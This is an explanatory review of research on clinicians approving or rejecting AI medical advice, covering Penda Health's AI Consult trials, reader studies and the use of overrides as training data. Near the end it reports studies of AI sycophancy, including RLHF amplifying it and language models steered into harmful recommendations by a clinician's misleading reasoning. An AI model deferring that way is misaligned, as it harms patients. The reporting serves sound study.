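The FDA's exemption for decision support depends on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation, but seeing that basis doesn't reliably help them spot mistakes. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarize a randomised study from 2023 in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study they cite, explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

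A fluent explanation gives a doctor more reasons to agree with a recommendation, but it may not help her check whether the recommendation is right. If the explanation lists kidney function as a factor but doesn't show the patient's result, she has to trust that the software took it into account.

When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. So it was reasonable for physicians to give weight to a supporting citation. They were misled in the minority of cases where the passage was about the right subject but did not support the conclusion.

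Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should warn the physician when its search found little, distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that only discusses the topic, and require an explicit check before the physician changes her answer. They haven't yet tested these designs.

### Recording an answer first

Doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Physicians in the CORA experiment did this, but still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers after receiving wrong advice. The pathologists had recorded their estimates at least two weeks earlier, and they also switched. Recording an answer first may still reduce the harm from wrong advice, but neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start.

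Bokov and colleagues also describe a randomised trial, published in 2026, in which physicians who used AI made better diagnoses than those using conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. This is reassuring about overall accuracy, but it doesn't show which order better helps physicians resist wrong advice.

For drafted orders, the method would remove much of the reason for a draft, since the doctor would have to choose the drug and dose before seeing it. A hospital could still use the method for a few dangerous drugs or for a random sample of orders. The random sample would also let the hospital measure the two rates among its own doctors.

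### A second opinion from other models

Hospitals can also use software to warn clinicians about doubtful advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. The rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

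Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result among the remedies because it comes from real physicians facing wrong advice. The trial can't show whether the accuracy figure or the traffic light made the difference. The traffic light may also work less well in practice, because researchers planted these errors and other models might spot them easily. If all the models misread a case in the same way, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

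A stricter approach is to hide doubtful advice. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with emergency department records from Vanderbilt and a Boston hospital. One model predicted which arriving patients would soon die or need intensive care, and another predicted which patients would return within 30 days of discharge. A separate "auditor" model withheld predictions that were very uncertain or likely to be wrong.

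The original decisions came from the records, but the researchers simulated the clinicians' responses to the AI. The simulated clinicians accepted every warning about patients who were elderly or had complicated or severe conditions, and one in five warnings about other patients. They changed their minds only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had predicted.

The table gives the results on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the best of three auditors.

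| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians shown every prediction | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Arrival, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Arrival, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |

At discharge, the clinicians were better than the AI, and seeing all its predictions made their decisions worse. The auditor, which withheld some predictions, prevented most or all of that harm, although in Boston the clinicians would still have done slightly better with no AI. On arrival, the AI was better than the clinicians, and seeing all its predictions improved their decisions. Withholding some predictions lost at least half of that improvement, and the auditors lost even more when the researchers substituted an artificial model that was right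 95% of the time.

A hospital would therefore need to know whether its clinicians or its AI are better at a task before turning on an auditor, and the answer could change with the next model. Brown and colleagues also point out that real clinicians might respond differently from simulated ones. If clinicians learn that doubtful predictions never appear, they may trust the ones they see even more. An auditor that nobody updates could then start letting errors through when clinicians are no longer looking for them.

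## Do clinicians act on right recommendations, and do patients benefit?

An approval step lets clinicians reject good advice as well as bad. At hospital A in the earlier example, doctors stayed wrong in 13 of the 25 cases where the AI could have corrected them. If the doctor in the gabapentin case dismisses a correct kidney warning, her patient gets the same excessive dose as without the warning.

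The fullest evidence comes from Penda Health, the Kenyan chain of clinics with the traffic-light display. Researchers have tested its software, AI Consult, with real patients twice. The first study mainly measured clinicians' errors, and the second was a randomised trial of patient outcomes. Most of those patients saw a clinical officer, who trains for three years and then interns for one.

### A check that runs in the background

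Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians had to press a button to get its advice. According to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, they used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, with use rising from 4% to 47%. The researchers warned that overconfident clinicians will underuse any tool they have to ask for help.

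*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, from January 2025, which runs without the clinician requesting it. When the clinician fills in one of five important fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and clicks elsewhere, the EHR sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

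| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which she can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which she must acknowledge before continuing |

In AI Consult, the clinician writes the plan and the AI comments on it, which reverses the usual arrangement for drafted orders. The clinician can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything.

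Penda reached this design by trial and error. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An early version showed nothing when the AI flagged no problems, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green tick to let them move on. In another version, acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check of a half-written note, which produced another red alert.

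Penda also had to adjust the threshold for red. It kept the threshold strict for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, but relaxed it for gaps in the patient's history. The AI's requests for more history were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required too big a change in how clinicians worked.

### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues reported comparing the two groups over 39,849 visits, but their counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

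A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The paper reports how much each type of error fell after the first month and how many visits it took to prevent one error. The approximate error rates below are calculated from those figures.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
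| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Raters found a treatment error in about half of the visits even when clinicians had AI Consult. The error rates are rough because two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The comparison between clinicians with and without AI Consult is more reliable, since the same panel rated both groups. But the raters saw only the records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller documentation rather than better care.

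### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

In the first month with AI Consult, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could easily have been chance. Penda's managers thought that most red alerts were sound and that clinicians weren't acting on them.

They could measure this because the software rechecks the record after each change, and the colour usually turns yellow or green if the clinician has fixed the problem. Penda called a visit "left in red" if the last check in any category was still red. Penda also ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians who didn't have it, so it knew how often their visits would have ended in red. At the start, the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had barely changed what they did.

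One cause was that the software had slowed down under heavy use, so some advice arrived too late. Penda's engineers fixed that. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

Penda also used ordinary management methods. It chose a respected clinician at each clinic to explain the tool and coach colleagues, and its training sessions used real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care. It told clinicians how often they left visits in red and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. The share of visits left in red then fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. But the clinicians who left the most visits in red got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had stopped paying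 attention.

As with ranking by acceptance rate, some clinicians may game the measure, for instance by adding whatever words turn the alert green. At Penda, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose treatment check ended in red, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. The colour therefore corresponded to treatment quality, but a green result is still weak evidence that a plan is sound. For the choice of tests, the colour had no clear relation to the error rate.

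Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians without it. Korom and colleagues think clinicians were learning medicine from the alerts. Clinicians may also have been learning how to write notes that didn't trigger red alerts.

Responding to advice took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, a difference that would add more than an hour to a day of 20 visits.

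The effect on patients was unclear. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients.

Staff also filed 12 safety reports. Reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm, but they found three cases in each group where following its alerts might have prevented or reduced harm. Each group's three cases included a death. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had recommended giving oxygen. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the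 clinician had seen them.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better when clinicians had AI Consult. Their trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no part in designing or analysing it.

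The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77). But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher (0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not show that patients benefited.

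The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted result leaned in favour of AI Consult. The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the two groups had very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at a clinic like Zimmerman, perhaps because its patients are sicker, the AI group's raw rate will be higher for reasons unrelated to the AI.

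An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics together | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

The AI cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but total failures are higher with AI because most of the patients treated with it came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. The adjusted analysis is fairer because it in effect compares patients within the same clinic. Its result still depends a good deal on the statistical model, because the trial had only 196 failures, or about two per clinician.

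Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which would have been a very large effect for an advice tool. Reliably detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would require more than 30,000 patients, by the usual sample-size formula and with the same allowance for clustering.

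The clinicians' written work did improve with AI Consult. When the expert panel reviewed 2,000 records, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the large increase in time seen in the rollout did not recur. Antibiotics cost 15 cents less per patient with AI Consult. The language model cost four cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and running the system.

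The researchers found no such improvement in specific treatment decisions. Clinicians with the tool were no better at using antibiotics for fever or avoiding unnecessary malaria drugs. Of the adults they newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment, compared with 24% of those diagnosed by clinicians without the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial may also have underestimated how much AI Consult can help. It began at the same clinics four days after the rollout ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the alerts. Penda's standards were also already fairly high, because it audited its clinicians and gave them feedback.

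### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

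The counts in the paper's flow diagram imply that this verdict depended heavily on whether the clinician had complied:

| Clinician's response | Cases | Panel judged the response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

On this evidence, clinicians discarded far more good advice than bad at the approval step. But the panel worked from records, which leave out some of what the clinician knew. A patient may have refused a test because she couldn't afford it, or the pharmacy may have run out of the recommended drug. The clinician may have asked the question the AI suggested without recording the answer.

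Clinicians in the earlier rollout also described red alerts they had good reason to ignore. One complained that the software flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. Another said it marked a treatment as incomplete when the patient needed only a single immediate dose.

The AI's advice may also have influenced the reviewers, who had to read it in order to rate it.

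Still, unseen reasons would have to be very common to account for the whole result. Even if clinicians had a good unseen reason for half of the 716 decisions that the panel called unjustified, more than a third of all their decisions would still have been unjustified.

### Why better decisions may not show up in patients

Fewer patients came to harm than might be expected if clinicians ignored so much good advice, partly because advice can be "safe and appropriate" without being necessary. For example, asking about allergies is nearly always appropriate, but skipping the question harms only the few patients who have an allergy.

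Many of Penda's patients would also have recovered under any reasonable plan, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Much of primary care deals with conditions that get better by themselves, so even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning may change outcomes very little. Hospital admissions and deaths matter more but are rare, with 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other group. The researchers estimate that a trial would need over 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

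Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of some good decisions. Treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later, but it will not make the patient feel better within two weeks.

Some outcome measures may make bad care look better. In the 2025 rollout, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were more satisfied when they left with the drugs they had expected. A clinician who follows the AI's advice and withholds an unnecessary antibiotic could therefore see more patients go to another clinic.

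### Thirteen ear specialists and 100 images

In a reader study, researchers know the right answer in advance, so they can count how often doctors reject correct advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear, nose and throat doctors in Seoul to diagnose 100 images of eardrums. Three months later, the doctors saw the same images in a different order, this time with an AI's diagnosis. The AI's main diagnosis was right for 95 of the 100 images.

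The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of those (79.2%) and were then right 95.9% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right 31.7% of the time.

| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
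| Accepted the AI's answer when they had disagreed | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Right after rejecting it | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |

The professors scored highest without AI, but they rejected its advice most often and scored lower than the senior residents with AI assistance. All three groups scored below the AI's 95%.

The published counts give an estimated correct adoption rate of 84% to 87% and an estimated correct resistance rate of 68% to 72%. The doctors rejected the AI's answer at least 55 times when it was right, and they reached the right diagnosis 33 times when the AI was wrong. In those 499 disagreements, they would have made fewer mistakes by always following the AI.

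When the doctors and the AI disagreed, the doctors were usually wrong, mainly because the AI was right 95% of the time and the doctors 65%. The researchers had also kept only images on which two specialists agreed, which probably removed the hardest cases and favoured the AI. The doctors spent a median of three seconds on each image and had no patient to examine.

In 33 of the 46 cases where doctors replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the AI's advice had matched their first answer, so the advice did not prompt those changes. Doctors can change their minds on their own when a few months pass between readings, as the pathologists did with their tumour estimates.

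Rejecting an AI's advice can be the better habit when the AI is weaker. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians six difficult cases in which an AI often recommended a poor treatment. Physicians who saw its plain recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the AI. The same AI had done better overall than the original doctors when the researchers tested it on past patients, but it did much worse in complex cases. A hospital might therefore accept the AI's recommendations in routine cases and require a doctor's judgment in complex ones, if it can tell them apart beforehand.

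### Nine physicians and 200 written cases

Doctors may also accept advice more readily outside their own field. Google researchers examined this in a small study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, November 2026). Nine primary care physicians wrote management plans for 200 invented patients, one physician per case. They then saw a plan from Google's Gemini model and could revise their own. A second AI scored both versions against BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work.

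| Type of case | Plans that met the guidance before | After | Physician changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinic (95) | 61% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Emergency or general hospital (52) | 52% | 73% | 13.5% |
| Specialist (53) | 30% | 60% | 7.5% |
| All (200) | 50.5% | 70.0% | 16% |

The physicians sensibly used the AI most where they knew least. When they revised their plans, 51 improved by at least one grade and six got worse. They also screened the AI's suggestions, and one physician rejected a suggestion to start a thyroid drug before a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

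The scores probably overstate the benefit. Most revisions added something, such as a test, a referral or another possible diagnosis, and the scoring penalised omissions more than unnecessary additions. Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that working doctors deliberately leave things out to save money or to wait and see, while a language model can list every test without those constraints. They cite research in which language models recommended more expensive care than the treating physicians did. The study also had no group that revised its plans without AI, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

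### Approval compared with no approval

Critics of case-by-case approval can use these results to argue that clinicians waste much of a good AI's advice. Defenders can reply that coaching is a remedy, since it halved the share of visits left in red during the rollout at Penda. But a clinician made the final decision in all of these studies, so they can't show what would have happened to patients if the AI's advice had taken effect without a clinician's approval.

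A search found no trial that randomly assigned patients to the same AI with or without clinician approval and then compared their health, though several trials come close.

In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025), an AI proposed daily insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai, and physicians confirmed each dose on their morning round. They adopted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9%). Over five days, patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses were chosen by senior specialists. The researchers concluded that the AI was not inferior to the specialists.

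Since the physicians changed almost nothing, these results are close to what the AI would have achieved alone. Approval may have added little, although one of the eight doses they declined could have sent a patient's glucose dangerously low. With only 149 patients in the trial, such an event might by chance not have occurred even without physician approval.

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested a weaker form of approval at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. A scoring program picked out patients with advanced cancer who might benefit from palliative care, which treats symptoms and supports patients alongside their cancer treatment. At seven clinics, the oncologist received a message and had 48 hours to opt out with a reason. Otherwise, a nurse called the patient and offered a palliative care visit. At the other eight clinics,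 oncologists had to start any referral themselves.

Oncologists opted out for only 31 of 296 patients. Within 12 weeks, 44% of patients at the opt-out clinics had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8% at the clinics providing ordinary care. Among patients who died, fewer at the opt-out clinics had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks (6.5% against 16.1%). Patients reported no better quality of life, but many did not complete the surveys. When referrals went ahead unless the oncologist opted out, far more patients received the recommended care, but the effect on their outcomes was mixed. The trial did not compare the opt-out with a system in which doctors had to approve each referral. Patients also had to agree, and a researcher had already checked each chart.

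In other trials, the AI acts with less supervision, but the groups being compared differ in several ways at once. Medical Economics describes a 2023 trial in which patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while patients under standard physician care took more than 56. The AI group may have done better because the advice was good or because it came more often than doctor's appointments. For drug prescriptions in general, *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* notes that researchers have rarely tested AI models prospectively. The same team had run one small trial of an autonomous agent that prescribed a preventive drug to transplant patients.

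Utah could run the missing trial within its renewal pilot. Once the AI had passed its first 250 reviews for a drug class, the state could randomly send half of the later requests to a physician for approval and let the AI act on the rest immediately. Other physicians would then check every decision without knowing which group it came from, and the state would record missed doses and hospital visits in both groups. If 1% of renewals were wrong without approval and 0.6% with it, the trial would need about 7,800 requests in each group to detect the difference reliably. The trial would also measure how many patients ran out of medicine while waiting for a physician to approve a correct renewal.

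## Can records of acceptance and rejection correct the AI?

Clinician approval might make AI safer over time even if doctors miss most of its errors. In the earlier message example, doctors missed 133 of 200 faulty drafts but corrected the other 67. If many of the faults had the same cause, 67 corrections would be plenty to reveal it, and fixing that cause once would protect every later patient. On this view, approval is a check on the AI as well as on the individual order, because the developer or the model can learn from each acceptance or rejection.

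People can read clinicians' answers, work out what went wrong and change the software. Or a developer can use the answers as training data, possibly without anyone reading most of them.

Hospitals already use override data to find faulty alerts, but the data don't always show why clinicians override them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of one alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its rules, and the likely cause emerged only in interviews. Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at around that time.

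### Overrides as preference data

In April 2026, Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude proposed using overrides to train the AI directly. Preference training uses pairs of answers, with the one people preferred marked in each, to make a model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that developers often do this in two stages. They use people's choices to build a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the main model to produce answers that score higher without moving too far from its original behaviour.

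If the scribe drafts gabapentin three times a day and the doctor changes it to once a day, the two orders form a pair in which the doctor's version is preferred. Singh and colleagues consider edits the most informative response because an edit shows that the recommendation was nearly right and how it should change. If the doctor rejects a recommendation without giving an alternative, the developer has to pair it with whatever the doctor ordered later.

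Each pair also needs context: the patient's condition, the clinician's skill in that area, how the clinic earns money, and what happened to the patient afterwards. Payment can influence a choice that looks purely clinical. A clinic that earns a fee for each visit gains from referring a heart failure patient to a cardiologist, even if its own doctor could have started the recommended drug.

In the proposal, the probability that a clinician prefers her own action *a* to the recommendation *r* is:

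P(*a* preferred to *r*) = σ(β[R(*a*) − R(*r*)])

R is the reward model's score for an action, given the patient and the clinic. The function σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1, and β is larger for clinicians with more skill in the area. If one action scores one point higher than the other, a clinician with a β of 0.5 would choose it 62% of the time, and one with a β of 2 would choose it 88% of the time. A skilled clinician's choice is therefore stronger evidence about which action is better.

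This weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Suppose 35 of 50 doctors reject a correct recommendation to start a heart drug because they have never prescribed it. If every answer counts equally, the AI learns to stop recommending the drug. In a simple weighted vote, each of the 15 experienced doctors would need more than 2.3 times the weight of each of the others to reverse that result.

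The system estimates each clinician's skill partly from how well the reward model predicts her choices. This is circular, because a doctor who agrees with the model is rated as more skilled, which gives her answers more weight. Singh and colleagues recognise the problem and would check the trained model against patient outcomes not used in training, rejecting it if the actions it ranked higher were associated with worse results.

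They also describe a mistake that overrides can't correct. Once the AI stops making a recommendation, clinicians can't accept or reject it, so no new responses can show that dropping it was wrong. The developer would have to bring back some dropped recommendations occasionally and compare the AI's advice with clinical guidelines.

The proposal came from work on one platform, and the paper reports no test of whether the method improves recommendations or patients' health. Singh and colleagues say validation is under way.

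### One override with four explanations

Suppose four doctors each dismiss the same kidney warning, leave gabapentin at 300 mg three times a day and give no reason. The feedback record contains four identical answers, but the doctors had different reasons:

| What happened | Data that would help to show it | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was wrong. The kidney result came from a brief illness, and the patient has recovered. | A newer blood test | Make the service check for recent results |
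| The patient refused a lower dose because it had not controlled her pain before. | A note of the conversation and her earlier prescriptions | Keep the advice, and let doctors record a refusal |
| The doctor had no time and meant to change the dose later. | The number of patients waiting, and a dose change soon afterwards | Leave the answer out of training, and show the warning at a better moment |
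| The doctor made a mistake. | A current, low kidney result, no reason in the notes, and a pharmacist who independently chooses a lower dose | Keep the advice and make the warning clearer |

A model trained on all four answers as corrections would learn to accept high doses in patients with poor kidney function. None of the four answers justifies that, including the one from the doctor who was right to override, because that patient's kidneys had recovered.

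The patient's outcome alone wouldn't distinguish these cases. The patient whose doctor made a mistake might come to no harm, while the one who refused a lower dose might fall for some other reason. Someone would have to read the charts, which is practical only for a sample.

Singh and colleagues propose that software estimate the type of each override from the doctor's alternative, her past answers, her colleagues' answers and any stated reason. The stated reasons may not help much. In two Saudi hospitals, clinicians selected no reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. They typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those comments were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

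### Edits based on facts the AI never had

A correct edit can still be bad training data if the software lacked the information behind it. For example, a doctor may rightly lower a patient's gabapentin dose because the patient has just told her about a fall. If the software has no record of the fall, it can't learn from this edit when to lower a dose. It may instead learn to lower doses at random, or to write about falls that nobody mentioned.

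*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined edits to notes that an AI scribe had drafted for 30,000 visits. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. The lead researchers were interns at Abridge, which sells AI scribes.

They then tested what happens when a developer trains on such edits. No public set of real edits existed, so they had GPT-5.5 revise AI-drafted hospital discharge summaries to match the ones clinicians had written. Three small language models trained on all these edits produced summaries that were closer to the clinicians' own but contained more statements that the patient's record didn't support. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

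When the researchers removed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on every edit. The model trained only on supported edits did as well as or better than the original in nine.

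The result comes from simulated edits and small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a commercial scribe. In one check, the filter agreed with clinicians only 78% of the time about whether the record supported an edit. The unsupported edits still show the developer what information the software lacks. If doctors keep adding falls to the notes, the hospital could start asking patients about falls before the visit.

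### Who gives feedback

Voluntary feedback comes from a small and unusual group of clinicians. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments on one scribe at a large hospital system in California. Physicians left 467 comments on 50,123 visits. One physician wrote 151 of them, and 415 of the 470 physicians wrote none. A group of complaints about sleep medicine seems to have come from a single specialist, so it can't show that the scribe was worse at sleep medicine than at anything else.

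The lack of reports about the other notes doesn't show that they were safe, because a doctor can miss a wrong dose or can correct it without reporting it.

At an academic medical center that built a language model into its EHR, users gave a thumbs up or down to 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes et al., 2026) reports that trainee doctors used the system often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it much more often. A model tuned on these ratings would learn more about nurses' preferences than about trainees'.

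Unell and colleagues also tried to predict, before the system produced an answer, whether the user would reject it. Their predictions improved by about 16% when they considered the user's profession, the user's department and the language model in use, as well as the text of the question. So a rejection partly reflects who is asking. They point out that users may reject a correct answer because it doesn't suit their style or situation.

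An approval step that every doctor must answer avoids much of this problem, but it also records hurried clicks from doctors who would otherwise not have responded.

### What changed at Hyperscribe

Shah and colleagues describe a working system that uses clinicians' comments to correct an AI. Between September and December 2025, users of Hyperscribe, the agent that turns a visit into chart entries, sent 107 pieces of written feedback. The developers traced each complaint to a stage of the software, changed that stage and tested the new version before releasing it. When clinicians complained that treatment plans were too short, for example, the developers changed how the software picked out instructions, and those complaints almost disappeared.

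Error reports fell from 79% of the feedback in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. These shares don't measure how often the software was wrong, and they could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. Frustrated users may also have stopped commenting or stopped using the tool. But complaints about particular faults fell soon after the developers had worked on them, which is reasonable evidence that the comments helped.

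The developers also needed a way to check that a repair had not made something else worse. Twenty clinicians wrote two scoring rubrics for each of 823 cases, 1,646 in all. Each rubric lists what a good note for that patient should contain and how much each item matters. A language model then used the rubrics to score notes from seven versions of Hyperscribe.

| Version | Main change | Median score |
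|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 84.0% |
| 2 | New instructions and guardrails | 83.9% |
| 3 | More structured output | 83.6% |
| 4 | Section-by-section detection | 83.3% |
| 5 | Newer underlying models | 94.7% |
| 6 | Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% |
| 7 | Shorter instructions | 94.3% |

The largest gain coincided with the switch to newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. After the developers' own changes in versions 2 to 4, the median score was slightly lower. Those changes may have fixed faults that mattered to particular users without changing the score of a typical note, but the table gives little evidence that clinicians' feedback drove the overall improvement.

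Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the rubrics, and four of the nine researchers worked for it as employees or contractors. The other five had helped to evaluate the software. Clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics and found treatment plans especially hard to turn into scoring criteria, although errors in those plans are the most likely to become orders. The companion paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), reports that clinicians agreed only moderately when they ranked the same notes. A developer who follows one clinician's corrections may therefore make the notes worse for another.

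Hyperscribe's developers learned from comments clinicians chose to write, not from clicks on "accept" or "reject". When a clinician commented that the software had confused a patient with her father, the developers knew what to repair, whereas from a rejected draft they would have known only that something was wrong.

### When the AI follows the clinician

Learning from clinicians' acceptances and rejections assumes that the AI's recommendations are independent of the clinician's judgment. But an AI in the EHR often reads the clinician's notes before it makes a recommendation, and those notes may already reveal her opinion.

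*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how a clinician's reasoning affects AI recommendations, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model first suggested diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one version, the reasoning was expert and included the correct diagnosis. In another, it was misleading, left out the correct diagnosis and proposed next steps that could harm the patient.

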